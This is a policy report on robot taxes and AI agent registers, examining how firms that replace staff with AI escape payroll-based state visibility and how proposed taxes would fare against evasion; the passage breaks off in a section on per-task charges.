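# Robot taxes and AI agent registration as ways to keep firms visible to the state

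## What the state learns about a firm from its employees

A robot tax is any tax meant to fall on automated work as wage taxes fall on human work. A register of AI agents is a database in which a state or an approved body lists AI systems that act on someone's behalf and the people or firms responsible for them. Both ideas come up because software can now do some of the work that firms used to get from staff. Much of the debate about the tax is about revenue, and the sums are large. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put labour's share of US federal tax revenue at about three quarters.

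Payrolls give governments information as well as money. An employer that withholds tax from a clerk's pay has to report who the clerk is and how much the clerk earned. From millions of such reports, officials can work out which firms exist, roughly how big they are and whether they are still in business. In this report, administrative visibility means what public bodies can learn about a firm from records they receive routinely, without a special investigation. The employment trail is the part that comes from employing people. It includes reports, payments and the workers themselves, who are potential witnesses if the firm does something wrong. A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents may go on trading as before, but it stops producing most of that trail.

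### What American employers file

The United States has no single payroll report. It has a pile of them, which different agencies collect for different purposes.

Each year, an employer fills in a Form W-2, the wage and tax statement, for each employee. One copy goes to the Social Security Administration, which uses it to compute the worker's future benefits. Others go to the worker and to the state or local tax department, if there is one. The IRS, the federal tax agency, set the most recent deadline at 2 February 2026. A cover form, the W-3, gives the totals. Together, the two forms show how many people the firm paid during the year and how much each received.

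Firms file Form 941, the payroll tax return, every quarter, and it is due a month after the quarter ends. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 941*, firms report their headcount for the pay period that includes the 12th of the quarter's last month on line 1, and total wages on line 2. Other lines cover the income tax withheld and the Social Security and Medicare taxes, which for most workers total 15.3% of pay, including both the employer's and employee's shares. Firms that owed more than $50,000 in these taxes over an earlier twelve-month period must pay them on a semiweekly schedule, so the payments follow paydays fairly closely.

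Form 941 is also the best evidence of whether a firm is still operating. After its first Form 941, an ordinary employer must file one every quarter, even for a quarter without wages, until it files a final return. The final return gives the date of the last wage payment, the name of whoever keeps the payroll records, and where they are kept. If the business changes hands, the buyer and seller both file for that quarter and attach the new owner's name. A firm therefore can't stop reporting without leaving a missing return. All of these filings carry the same nine-digit employer identification number, which a business keeps for life.

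The states run a parallel system for unemployment insurance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program*, virtually all employers must report each employee's total pay every quarter. The state needs these records to calculate the firm's contributions and the benefits of workers who lose their jobs. The records cover pay well but almost nothing else. Some states also collect occupation, hours or place of work, but they define these items differently (one asks for a standard occupation code, another for a job title), and others don't ask for occupation at all. The system excludes self-employed people, so firms that rely on contractors were already hard for the state to see before automation.

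Alongside the list of names, employers send the state a contributions report with employment and wage totals. It normally covers everything a firm does in that state and doesn't split the figures by site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* describes two surveys that add detail. One goes each year to about a third of private businesses with more than three employees and checks their address and industry. The other goes every quarter to firms with several worksites and collects jobs and wages at each. Such sites made up 17% of establishments in late 2023 but 45% of employment. If employment has changed sharply since the last report, the online form for this second survey prompts the employer for a reason. This makes it one of the few routine filings in which an employer might write that software had taken over the work. Officials who can't tell from a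 company's website what it does are advised to look at which jobs it is advertising, so identifying a firm's business can also depend on its hiring.

Many parts of government depend on these state files. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Vital Importance of UI and QCEW Files* reports that they supply 94% of the wage component of official personal income figures, and lists other users from state revenue forecasters to transport planners. Officials also use the wage records to trace successor firms, presumably because a group of named workers moving to a new employer number at once suggests an old business under a new name.

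New-hire reports are faster. Within 20 days of hiring someone, an employer must send a state directory the worker's name, address, Social Security number and start date, along with its own name, address and identification number, according to the Office of Child Support Enforcement. The state passes this information to a national directory. The main purpose, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *New Hire Reporting*, is to find parents who owe child support, and after a match, the child support agency must issue an order to withhold income within two days. The reports are also used to catch people who claim benefits while working. As a by-product, they show which firms are hiring, almost as it happens.

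Injury records are patchier. Employers who must keep an injury log hold it at the worksite for at least five years and post a summary there each spring, and current and former employees can ask for copies, according to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. Only some of this information routinely reaches the government. Under OSHA's *Final Rule Issued to Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, establishments with 100 or more employees in designated high-hazard industries must submit details of each case by 2 March, including where and how it happened. Others submit only annual totals, and only if they have at least 20 or 250 employees, depending on the industry. OSHA states that employers with ten or fewer staff throughout the previous year don't have to keep the log. Whole industries with low injury rates are also exempt, and OSHA's *Non-Mandatory Appendix A to Subpart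 B* lists law, accounting, software publishing, banking and insurance among them. These industries largely do office work, where an AI agent could plausibly replace a person, so the state often has no injury log for the jobs that agents might take over. Even exempt employers must report deaths and the most serious injuries.

All of these filings describe what has already happened, except the mass-layoff notice, which comes 60 days ahead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) applies to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting most part-timers. An employer must give notice if it plans to lay off at least 50 people at a single site within 30 days and they make up at least a third of the workforce there. The one-third test doesn't apply to layoffs of 500 or more people, or to the closing of a whole site or unit, which requires notice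 if at least 50 people will lose their jobs. Notice goes to the workers or their union, to a state unit that helps people who lose their jobs, and to the chief elected official of the local government. Smaller cuts within 90 days of each other are counted together unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. Resignations and retirements don't count. The Department of Labor doesn't enforce these rules, so workers, their representatives and local governments have to sue.

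The EEO-1, a yearly headcount by sex, race and job category, will probably end. Employers with 100 or more staff have sent it to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for some sixty years. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the commission voted 2–1 in July to end it. A final rule went to the White House for review on 9 November, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), and the commission never opened a filing window in 2026. The requirement is still formally in force. The form has only ten broad job categories, but it gives the federal government a record of what kinds of worker a named firm employs, which payroll returns don't contain. If it ends, the state will know less about firms' employees for reasons unrelated to AI.

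### Payday reporting in the United Kingdom

Britain collects much of the same information through a single reporting system. Under the official guidance *Payroll information to report to HMRC*, an employer sends the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), a Full Payment Submission on or before each payday. The submission covers everyone the employer pays, even people who earn less than £96 a week, according to the companion guidance *Running payroll*. HMRC's manual *Debt and return pursuit* lists the worker's name, National Insurance number, address, date of birth and tax code as part of each entry. An employer that paid nobody in a given month sends a different return, so HMRC has a record for that month too.

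The main advantage over the American system is speed. The Office for National Statistics counts employees from these submissions, and its June bulletin already estimated that the number had changed by only 2,000 in May (ONS, 2026). Such early figures are provisional, and a month after first estimating that the number fell by 0.3% in April, the ONS revised the fall to 0.2%. American statisticians get quicker figures from surveys, but state wage records take about six months to reach the Bureau of Labor Statistics in preliminary form and nine in final form.

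### A claims firm, before and after

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, with limited human direction. In insurance, it might open a claim, compare the photographs with the policy, ask the customer for a missing receipt and order the payment. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal often rents the underlying model from a provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it.

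Inference is running a trained model to get output. Providers usually bill for it by the token, a small piece of text or data that a model takes in or produces. A short English word is often one token and a long word several. All inference needs computing power, or compute, which people measure in operations, chip-hours or rental cost. A firm can also run a model on its own hardware. It then pays for machines and electricity, and no provider counts its tokens or bills it.

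A hypothetical firm settles 2 million insurance claims a year for insurers, from one office, with 200 employees who earn $60,000 each. The payroll is $12 million, or $6 a claim, and the Social Security and Medicare taxes on it come to $1,836,000. After the firm automates, it still settles 2 million claims a year, but with 12 employees, and it spends $600,000 a year on inference, or 30 cents a claim. If the 12 also earn $60,000 each, the payroll falls to $720,000 and those taxes to $110,160.

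Leaving staff turnover aside, a full year of the firm's filings would look like this:

| Record | 200 employees | 12 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Annual wage statements (W-2) | 200 | 12 |
| Quarterly payroll returns (941) | 4, each with wages of $3 million | 4, each with wages of $180,000 |
| State wage records | 800 | 48 |
| New-hire reports | One per hire | One per hire, but few hires |
| Injury log | None (exempt industry) | None (exempt industry) |
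| Mass-layoff notice | Due before a large cut | Outside the rules |
| EEO-1 headcount | Due while the requirement lasts | Below the threshold |
| Corporate tax return | 1 | 1 |

The firm still files payroll returns as often as before, and because $110,160 is well over $50,000, it stays on the same schedule for handing over the tax. But the returns no longer show how much work the firm does. When it had 200 clerks, taking on twice as many claims would have required a lot more clerks, and the headcount would have shown the increase within a quarter. With 12 employees, the volume of claims could double or halve and line 1 might still read 12. An official with only the payroll data would conclude that 94% of the business had closed.

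Whether anyone outside hears about the change in advance depends on how the firm dismisses people. If it dismisses 188 at once, it must give everyone 60 days' notice. If it dismisses them in four rounds of 47, each more than 90 days after the last, no round reaches 50 and it doesn't have to give any. It also wouldn't receive the survey in which employers explain sudden drops in employment, since that goes to firms with several worksites. New-hire reports fall too, though less noticeably. If a fifth of the staff turned over each year, the old firm would have sent about 40 a year, and the new one sends two or three.

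Three kinds of record survive the change largely intact. The corporate tax return still shows the firm's income and deductions, but the $600,000 for inference would normally be grouped with other business costs, where it looks much like rent or legal fees. The bank still has a record of every payment to the provider, but American tax officials don't routinely receive a firm's account statements and would have to ask for them. The sales invoices to the insurers track the volume of work better than anything else on the list, but they stay with the buyer and seller because the United States has no federal value-added tax that would give the government a regular reason to look at them. The evidence of what the firm does therefore still exists, but most of it no longer reaches the government unless an official requests it.

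Many proposals might fill the gap. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on digital services, tokens, robot services, robots and compute. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, groups a much longer list by who would pay, from data centre operators and chip importers to employers. His summary also gives reasons for taxing AI other than revenue. These are fairness, the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power. Better records aren't among them, but every one of these taxes would require somebody to file a return, which would itself be a record. A register of agents would create the record directly, with or without a tax. Officials can believe a wage report largely because the worker has a copy of the same figures, and neither a tax on AI nor a register provides that check by default. Could either produce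 records comparable to the ones the claims firm produced when 200 people worked there?

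## Why wage reports are hard to falsify

Suppose the claims firm pays a clerk $60,000 but reports only $40,000 on the wage statement it sends the government. The clerk also files a tax return, and if that return lists $60,000, the tax office has two figures for the same job and a reason to investigate. To avoid the mismatch, the firm needs the clerk to falsely report $40,000 too.

The firm's half of this exchange is a third-party report, which is information that someone else files about a taxpayer. The third party can be an employer, a bank or a supplier. Income that only the taxpayer reports is self-reported, and the tax office has no second report to compare it with.

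### How officials check a wage report

*Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018) describes how Norway reports and taxes wages. The employer withholds income tax and social security contributions from each wage payment and sends the money to the tax administration. It also gives the worker a wage slip showing the gross wage and the amount withheld. Once a year, the employer reports what each worker earned. The tax administration copies those figures into a draft tax return and sends it to the worker, who is legally responsible for correcting any mistakes. If the worker does nothing by the deadline, the return counts as filed.

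The worker has a financial reason to check the slip. If the employer withholds tax and keeps it, the employer owes the missing tax as long as the worker has a slip; otherwise, the worker has to pay it. An employer would therefore struggle to cheat for long without the worker noticing.

The United States checks wage reports more slowly. Workers fill in their own returns from the wage statement, and the IRS doesn't match those returns against employers' reports until long after the filing deadline. Until then, an employer can withhold tax from its workers' pay and keep it without getting caught.

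Benefit claims are another check on wage reports, sometimes years later. If a clerk loses a $60,000 job that the state's records list at $40,000, she will get a smaller benefit and has reason to complain. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) point out in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid contributions for them, and that these claims lead officials to firms that evade. They add that workers who have already lost their jobs risk less by reporting their employer.

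### How much difference a second report makes

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known evidence, a field experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

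The audits found that people had hidden well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, and around 40% of the income they had to report themselves. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was so little left to correct. The paper's title asks whether Danes are unwilling or unable to cheat, and the gap between the two kinds of income suggests that they are mostly unable.

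American figures look similar. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* says taxpayers report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some farm, rental and sole-proprietor income, the misreporting rate is about 55%. The IRS finds that compliance is higher with third-party reporting, and higher again if the payer also withholds tax. These are the most recent rates available, but the IRS based them on audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, adjusted to fit 2022. An update due in autumn 2025 hadn't appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

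The gap between 1% and 55% probably overstates the effect of a second report alone. Farmers, landlords and sole proprietors often deal in cash, which is easy to hide even if someone else also files a report. The near-zero rates for wages are also lower bounds, because auditors who work from documents, as the Danish ones did, rarely find wages that both the employer and the worker have left out.

### Why a large staff is hard to keep quiet

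Matching the employer's wage report against the worker's does not expose a false figure that both have agreed on. Audits are rare and fines are low, so the standard economic model of tax evasion, which weighs the tax saved against the risk of getting caught, predicts far more cheating than actually happens. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez explain the difference by the number of people who would have to keep the secret.

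Their model starts with a firm whose employees can all make a binding promise never to talk. Everyone then reports zero wages, since each reported dollar costs tax and brings them nothing, and they share the savings. In practice, the promise isn't binding. A large firm needs accurate books to run its business, many employees see those books, and any one of them can show them to the tax office. An employee might fall out with the boss, object on principle after joining the firm, or hand an inspector the real accounts by mistake.

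Let *p* be the chance that any one employee exposes the fraud, and *n* the number of employees. The chance that nobody talks is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, which is only an illustration, the claims firm's numbers are:

- for *n* = 200, 0.99^200, or about 13%
- for *n* = 12, 0.99^12, or about 89%

Whether cheating pays also depends on the fine. Suppose a firm that gets caught owes the evaded tax plus 30% of it, which was Norway's regular penalty in 2014. With 200 employees, the chance of exposure is 87%, so each dollar of evaded tax costs the firm $1.13 on average, more than paying the tax would. With 12 employees, it costs about 15 cents. In general, if the fine is a fraction *f* of the evaded tax, cheating pays only as long as (1 − *p*)^*n* is greater than *f*/(1 + *f*). With these numbers, cheating stops paying at 146 employees. A different *p* changes the threshold, but as long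 as both *p* and the fine are above zero, firms above some size lose money on average by cheating.

The formula assumes that one employee's decision to talk doesn't affect anyone else's. That is a strong assumption about people who work in the same office, since they may all fear the same manager or belong to the same family. If nobody in half of all firms would ever talk, and each employee in the other half has a 2% chance of talking, the average is still 1%, but the chance that a 200-person firm keeps its secret rises from 13% to 51%. For a 12-person firm, the chance hardly changes. So if employees tend to act alike, a large staff is a weaker safeguard against false reports than the formula implies.

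The model also assumes that officials act on every tip, which may be harder for the IRS than it used to be. By January 2026 it had 17,517 people in auditing and collections, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

How much a firm can hide depends on who knows about the fraud. If employees know only whether the firm misreports their own pay, it can misreport the pay of a few of its best-paid people without the others knowing. The number it can safely include is capped regardless of the firm's size, so the hidden share of wages approaches zero in very large firms. But Kleven and colleagues note that illegal tax shelters fit this case well, because only a handful of accountants understand them and the sums are large. A firm's bill for AI inference may be more like a shelter than a payroll, since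 perhaps one or two people in the claims firm would ever see it.

Governments can also reward employees who report hidden wages. If an informer gets a fixed share of whatever officials recover, an employee will stay quiet only when their own part of the hidden wages is at least that share of the total. With a 15% reward, seven employees can't all have parts that big, so someone in a 12-person firm would report. The IRS has offered 15–30% in cases where the evasion exceeds $2 million, but a 12-person firm with a $720,000 payroll couldn't evade that much in a year. The calculation also leaves out what an informer stands to lose, such as the job and the goodwill of colleagues. Kleven and colleagues accept that once those losses are substantial, rewards fully deter cheating only in larger firms.

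Random audits of Danish firms showed much less evasion in firms with more employees, which fits the general pattern. This doesn't prove that fear of informers is the reason, because small firms differ from large ones in other ways too. For example, many small firms can operate without proper books.

### When workers go along with it

Employers and workers do collude, and the tax rules often reward them for it. For every 100 kroner of wages that a Norwegian employer hid in 2014, the worker avoided about 35 kroner in income tax and social security contributions, and the employer avoided about 14 in its own contributions. The employer could not deduct the hidden wages from its taxable profits, which added at least 27 kroner to its profit tax, but together they were still roughly 20 kroner better off. If the firm also hid the sales that paid for the wages, it avoided profit tax and value-added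 tax as well.

Bjørneby and colleagues worked with the Norwegian tax administration to look for this kind of collusion. Unregistered workers had long been a problem for inspectors because they could always claim to have just started. In one series of Danish inspections in 2004, a third of unregistered workers said it was their first day. In 2014 Norway began requiring restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians and car repair and car care businesses to keep a list of everyone at work, with the times they started and finished. The experiment covered 2,462 such firms in the Oslo region. The tax administration randomly assigned 923 of them, within groups based on industry, size and risk, to unannounced visits, where inspectors compared the list with the people present.

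Firms assigned to a visit later reported 18% more in wages and 22% more employees than the control group. These figures exclude the largest tenth of firms, where the researchers thought collusion unlikely. Because the number of reported employees rose at least as much as reported wages, the firms had probably been leaving some workers out of their reports, not just paying reported workers extra in cash. The visits didn't change the share of firms that reported any wages, so the increase seems to have come from firms that already reported some.

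About half of the firms assigned a visit never got one, so a visit probably had a larger effect than being assigned one, but the estimates are too imprecise to say reliably how much larger. The effect was largest in the smallest firms, as the collusion model predicts, although the differences between size groups weren't statistically significant. The tax administration had chosen these trades because they offered good opportunities to cheat, so an insurance office, for example, is unlikely to have 18% of its wages missing.

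Still, Norway had withholding, wage slips and pre-filled returns, which ought to have prevented this. Matching exposes disagreement between two reports, and here the reports agreed. Some of the workers may have felt they had little choice, because an unskilled or unauthorised worker might have to accept undeclared wages or have no job at all. A pre-filled return that nobody corrects counts as filed, so a worker could take part by leaving the draft alone.

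Firms can underreport wages less when workers have more to gain from an accurate report. Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías (2013), in *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll-Tax Compliance*, compared the wages Mexican firms reported to the social security agency with the wages workers gave in a household survey. Registered firms underreported wages extensively, though larger firms complied better. In 1997, a pension reform tied benefits to reported wages more closely for younger workers than for older ones. Underreporting then fell for younger workers relative to older ones.

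Comparing age groups provides better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, since a change that affected all workers equally, such as a general crackdown, wouldn't have produced the difference. The comparison also makes it less likely that the gap between the two sets of figures was just bad survey data. Kumler and colleagues conclude that giving employees both incentives and information can improve what employers report. The decline was relative, though, and the reform didn't end the practice.

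### Five properties of the employment trail

These studies suggest that employment records are hard to falsify for five reasons. A second party also reports, its interests conflict with the firm's, its identity is difficult to duplicate, money leaves the firm, and officials have a person they can question.

Without a report from a second party, officials must rely on the firm's own report until somebody audits the firm. This is roughly the case for American sole proprietors whose income no one else reports. The second report has to come from someone the firm doesn't control, because otherwise the firm could make the two reports match.

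Employers and workers had only partly opposed interests in Norway's restaurants, whereas a pension reform in Mexico made their interests somewhat more opposed. Workers always have mixed interests, because they want low taxes now and good benefits later. Norway caps some benefits, so hiding part of a wage doesn't always reduce what the worker is entitled to. A government can therefore change how far the two sides' interests diverge by deciding what a worker loses if the reported wage is too low.

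A headcount is informative only if it is hard to inflate. A firm may want to look bigger than it is, perhaps because it gets a subsidy for every job, but it has to identify each worker it reports. To add 50 fake clerks to its payroll, the claims firm would need 50 Social Security numbers. If it used real ones, 50 people would find that they owed tax on wages they had never received. It also couldn't easily list the same clerk five times, because the repeated number would stand out, and no one works five full-time jobs.

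Workers and auditors can compare a wage slip with the amount that reached the bank. Reporting wages that the firm never paid is also costly. The claims firm would owe $153,000 in Social Security and Medicare taxes on an extra $1 million of invented payroll. Hiding wages is harder if officials can see what a firm buys and sells, because the missing wages then show up as extra profit. Matching invoices between firms therefore helps to check payrolls as well. Cash weakens all of these safeguards. Kleven and colleagues mention that small businesses in Eastern Europe commonly pay "envelope wages", where the employer pays part of the wage in cash and keeps it off the books.

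The last property is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in an ordinary year. Somebody who worked at the firm can tell an inspector which set of books is real and who ordered the second set. Kleven and colleagues' model relies heavily on this, assuming that officials can establish the true figures with an insider's help and can't detect the cheating without it. Norway's inspectors needed even less help, since they only had to ask the people in the kitchen for their names. After the claims firm automates, an inspector can still question its 12 employees about their own pay, but they will have seen only a small part of the work on its 2 million claims.

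## Taxing robots and software as if they were workers

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has made the best-known case for a robot tax. Delaney (2017), in *Bill Gates*, reported his view that governments should tax companies' use of robots that take over people's jobs. In August 2026 Gates repeated the proposal in an essay and added AI tokens to it. He wrote that an employer pays payroll taxes on a new worker's earnings but can usually deduct the full price of a robot immediately, so the tax system pushes firms towards machines. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, adds that Gates wants the tax to spare uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. That exemption alone would require firms to declare what each machine or AI system is for.

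### The neutrality argument

Gates complains that the tax system isn't neutral. Under a neutral system, a firm has no reason to prefer a clerk over a machine, or the reverse, if both do the job equally well and cost the same before tax.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the gap between taxes on labour and capital. They define the effective tax on labour as the share of an employer's spending on a worker that doesn't benefit the worker. They count the 15.3% payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10%, and treat a dollar of benefits as worth 65 cents to the person who gets it. This gives an effective labour tax of between 25.5% and 33.5%. The effective tax on capital is the share of an investment's return that is paid in tax. For equipment and software, they estimate it at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the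 2017 tax law.

Much of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the price of an asset sooner. Suppose a company that pays tax at 21% buys a $100 machine and deducts the full price at once, saving $21 in tax. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns, but it has in effect also paid 21% of the price, so the company earns the same percentage on its own money as it would without the tax. If the company borrowed to buy the machine, it can deduct the interest too, and the effective tax rate can drop below zero.

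A 2025 tax law made the immediate deduction permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the effective corporate tax rate on new equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and the rate on off-the-shelf software from 20.2% to 1.8%. For software bought entirely with debt, the rate is −23.3%, which is a subsidy. These figures come from a different model from the 2020 series and don't continue it, but in both models the tax on machines and software is far below Acemoglu and colleagues' figure for labour.

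Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, thinks the comparison is misleading. Firms deduct wages in the year they pay them, so deducting the full cost of a machine in the year they buy it treats the two the same way. The main remaining difference is the employer's share of payroll tax, which economists generally think workers bear through lower pay. If he is right about that, the tax may discourage people from working but gives firms little reason to replace them with machines.

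The rules on machines matter less to the claims firm than Gates's example suggests, because it rents its AI. It deducts the $600,000 it spends on inference in the same year, as it would wages. The fast deductions for hardware go to whoever owns the data centre, and benefit the firm only if they lower the provider's prices. Payroll tax makes a direct difference, because the firm would have to send in $91,800 of Social Security and Medicare taxes on $600,000 in wages, and it owes nothing comparable on inference.

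Even if the tax code favours machines, economists disagree about whether to tax automation in response. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the last few tasks that firms automate save little money but still put people out of work, so discouraging their automation sacrifices little and raises employment. With other taxes unchanged, the best automation tax in the model is 10.15%, so that firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than that. This tax raises employment by 1.14%. Korinek and Lockwood object that a tax on owning robots discourages productive investment, and would rather tax the services that robots provide to final consumers. Lawrence Katz, commenting on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, cited French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where a tax might therefore reduce it. Eric Zwick, another commenter, thought the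 paper underestimated how much the supply of capital responds to tax, since it used an elasticity of 0.65 when one earlier study had found 6 to 14. Whether a tax helps or harms may also change over time. TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026) presents a model in which any fixed tax does serious harm if AI turns out to help workers more than it replaces them, and proposes taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise.

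A government could also make the tax system more neutral without asking firms for new information. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) recommends bringing taxes on hiring and training closer to those on equipment and software, either by lowering the former or by raising the latter. The two routes have opposite effects on how much officials can see of a firm. The optimal taxes in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, and cutting the labour tax to that rate would abolish payroll tax almost entirely. The government would lose one of its main reasons for collecting quarterly payroll returns, although it would still need wage records to calculate benefits. Raising taxes on equipment by slowing deductions would add to the record, because a machine that a firm writes off over five years appears in five tax returns instead of one.

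### A levy on each machine

The simplest robot tax is a fixed charge per machine. A firm would declare once a year how many robots it operates, probably with their serial numbers and locations.

Officials could check firms' declarations of factory robots quite well. An inspector can walk in and count the machines. The manufacturer keeps a record of the buyer and must report its income from the sale, so the tax office could collect lists of buyers and compare them with the declarations. To hide a robot completely, the buyer would need the seller to leave out the sale too. People who work next to the robot also know it is there.

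The number of robots would be a poor measure of the work they do, though. A robot that runs three shifts a day would count the same as one that is unplugged. Firms would also have a reason to buy one four-armed machine instead of four one-armed machines, so the number of robots could fall while the amount of automated work grew.

A robot tax mostly misses software. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI. In the model, a robot tax reaches the physical robots inside the country but largely misses the income from AI, which goes abroad as a licence fee to the foreign owner. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, but the claims firm shows the same gap on a small scale, since it has no robots and would truthfully declare zero.

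### What the European Parliament kept

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, presented a draft report on robotics to its legal affairs committee. Shiller's *Robotization Without Taxation?* quotes a passage from the draft about a possible need to make companies report how far, and in what proportion, robotics and AI contributed to their results. The draft linked this reporting to taxation and social security contributions, and also proposed a register of robots.

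The resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 kept the proposed register but dropped the reporting requirement for companies. It called for an EU-wide registration system for advanced robots, limited to categories where this was relevant and necessary. The call was a request to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, and put no duty on robot owners.

The Parliament had dropped the proposal that came closer to replacing a payroll, under which companies would have reported how much of their business depended on machines, not just which machines existed. But these reports would have been very hard to check. If either the claims firm's software or its 12 employees stopped work, the insurers would soon take their business elsewhere, so the firm could plausibly credit almost all of its revenue to the software or almost all of it to the staff. No invoice or bank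 transfer shows the right split, and nobody outside the firm would have another figure to compare with the one it reported.

The resolution's description of a smart robot required at least a minor physical form, so the register wouldn't have covered a system that settles insurance claims from a rented server.

### A wage for the machine

Xavier Oberson, a tax lawyer at the University of Geneva, was one of the first academics to propose a robot tax. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, he borrowed the idea from a Swiss tax on homeowners, who owe tax on the rent their homes could have earned. Under his proposal, a firm would owe tax on an imputed wage for each robot, roughly what it would have paid people to do the work.

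The tax is easy to calculate for the claims firm's first year of automation. The firm replaced 188 clerks who each earned $60,000, so the imputed wages are $11.28 million. At 15.3%, the tax on them is $1,725,840, the same amount the government lost in Social Security and Medicare taxes. Officials could check the number of clerks and their pay against the previous year's wage statements.

That works only while the old payroll is a sensible guide. Suppose that five years later the firm settles 4 million claims a year. Doing this by hand might have taken about 400 employees, or perhaps 300 with better ordinary software. The firm would argue for 300, and the tax office would have no workers to ask whether that was right. A new competitor that had used AI from the start would be even harder to assess, because it would have no old payroll to use as a guide.

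The Swiss tax has a more lasting benchmark than Oberson's, because assessors can look at what tenants pay for similar homes nearby, and there will probably always be tenants. If most insurers and claims firms automate, few clerks will be left whose pay could serve as a benchmark. Assessors would then have to base the machine's wage on old figures adjusted for inflation, or on a formula.

Nobody receives an imputed wage, so there is no payment for a bank to record, and no one's pension shrinks if the firm reports too low a figure. A report of imputed wages starts with none of the five properties that make an ordinary wage report hard to falsify, apart from whatever the old payroll can still confirm.

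Some tax scholars would go further and make the AI system itself a legal person that pays tax. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Transformer that technology companies will probably put autonomous systems into separate companies anyway to limit their liability. Each of these companies would file its own tax return, so officials would at least see what the system earned and spent. But the same owner would often control both the company that sells the system's work and the one that buys it, so officials couldn't rely on one return to check the other.

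### Denying the deduction

A government could deny firms tax deductions for the cost of automation instead of charging a new tax. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor at Texas A&M University–Kingsville, suggested one version to a US senator's staff. Firms would lose some or all of the deduction for interest on money they borrow to invest in AI or robots that replace jobs.

Deductions are a useful source of information because firms ask for them. A company that wants to deduct a machine has to keep evidence that it bought one, and the seller's invoice confirms the purchase. But the tax would depend on whether the machine replaced anyone, and the invoice shows only the product and its price. Only the firm knows whether the machine replaced workers, and the tax gives it a reason to deny that. Interest is even harder to link to automation, because a firm that needs both a new office and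 a robot can borrow for the office and pay for the robot in cash.

Firms already relabel assets to get faster tax deductions. Companies can deduct the cost of equipment faster than the cost of buildings, and in his comment on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, Zwick describes consultants who specialise in reclassifying built-in features of new buildings as equipment. These consultants have their own professional society, with a code of ethics. Katz expected similar relabelling under an automation tax, especially for software, because programs that replace workers and programs that help them belong to the same asset class.

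Recent bills in the US Congress avoid much of this by defining the taxpayer instead of the purpose. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, describe two proposals that would take the immediate deduction away from businesses that control AI data centres. They expect Senator Mark Warner's version to raise $29.9 billion over ten years, though they think the proposals would make the tax code considerably more complex. A data centre is hard to hide, and its electricity supplier could confirm that it is running. But the owner's tax return would not show which firms had used the data centre to replace staff, and the claims firm's own return would stay the same.

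South Korea has come closest to trying this approach. In 2017, the government announced it would reduce the tax credit for companies that invested in automation equipment by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although companies still got a credit. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that an empirical study of the policy suggested it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. This gives some support to the view that tax affects how much firms automate, but their response to a credit for buying equipment is a poor guide to how they would react to a tax on software they rent.

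The South Korean case also suggests that a subsidy may be better than a tax at getting firms to reveal automation. To get the credit, a company had to tell the tax office that it was automating. A smaller credit gives companies less reason to report it, and a tax would give them a reason to describe the same machines as something else. Officials would still have to watch for firms that exaggerate their automation, but they could ask for proof before granting the credit.

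### A charge for each task

Zak Kidd, founder of the technology company AskHumans, has been pitching state governors a tax on tasks. A business would pay a fee for each task that a humanoid robot performs in place of a human worker. In *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'* (Angelo, 2026), Kidd gives the example of a hotel that replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2. The hotel could pay a modest tax on the robot's work and still save money.

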